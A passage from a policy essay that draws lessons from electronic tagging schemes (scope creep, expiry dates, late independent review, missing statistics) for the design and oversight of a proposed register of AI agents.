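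Expiry dates have worked better for individual tags than for whole programmes. An alcohol tag imposed by a court comes off after 120 days at most. But the compulsory scheme for thieves was still officially a pilot in 2026, five years after it began, and the ministry was preparing to extend it nationwide.

A budget dispute stopped North Carolina's programme for three days in 2025. Judges and court officials contacted the legislature, the chief justice and the media, and the state found the money. They may have been right to press for it, since defendants and victims were relying on the system. But if a register of AI agents had an expiry date, the banks and websites that had come to depend on it would press for renewal in the same way. An expiry date would be more useful if renewal required a published evaluation, and the register returned to its original scope without one.

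Independent reviewers have found faults in tagging, but usually late. Grady waited six years for a final court ruling, and the ICO ruled on the asylum pilot after it had ended. The ICO's main complaint was that the Home Office had not properly assessed the risks at the outset, so the best time for an outside check is before a scheme starts or expands.

Reviewers also need information that shows whether tracking is spreading to new groups or new uses. Official statistics for England and Wales count tagged people by type of order and type of device, but they don't show how many would otherwise have been in prison or how often police searched their location records. A registry of AI agents could publish from the start which kinds of agent it covers and why, and how many times each public body has requested their records. If a tax office's requests rose from ten a year to 10,000, it would then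 have to explain the increase while the requests could still be refused.
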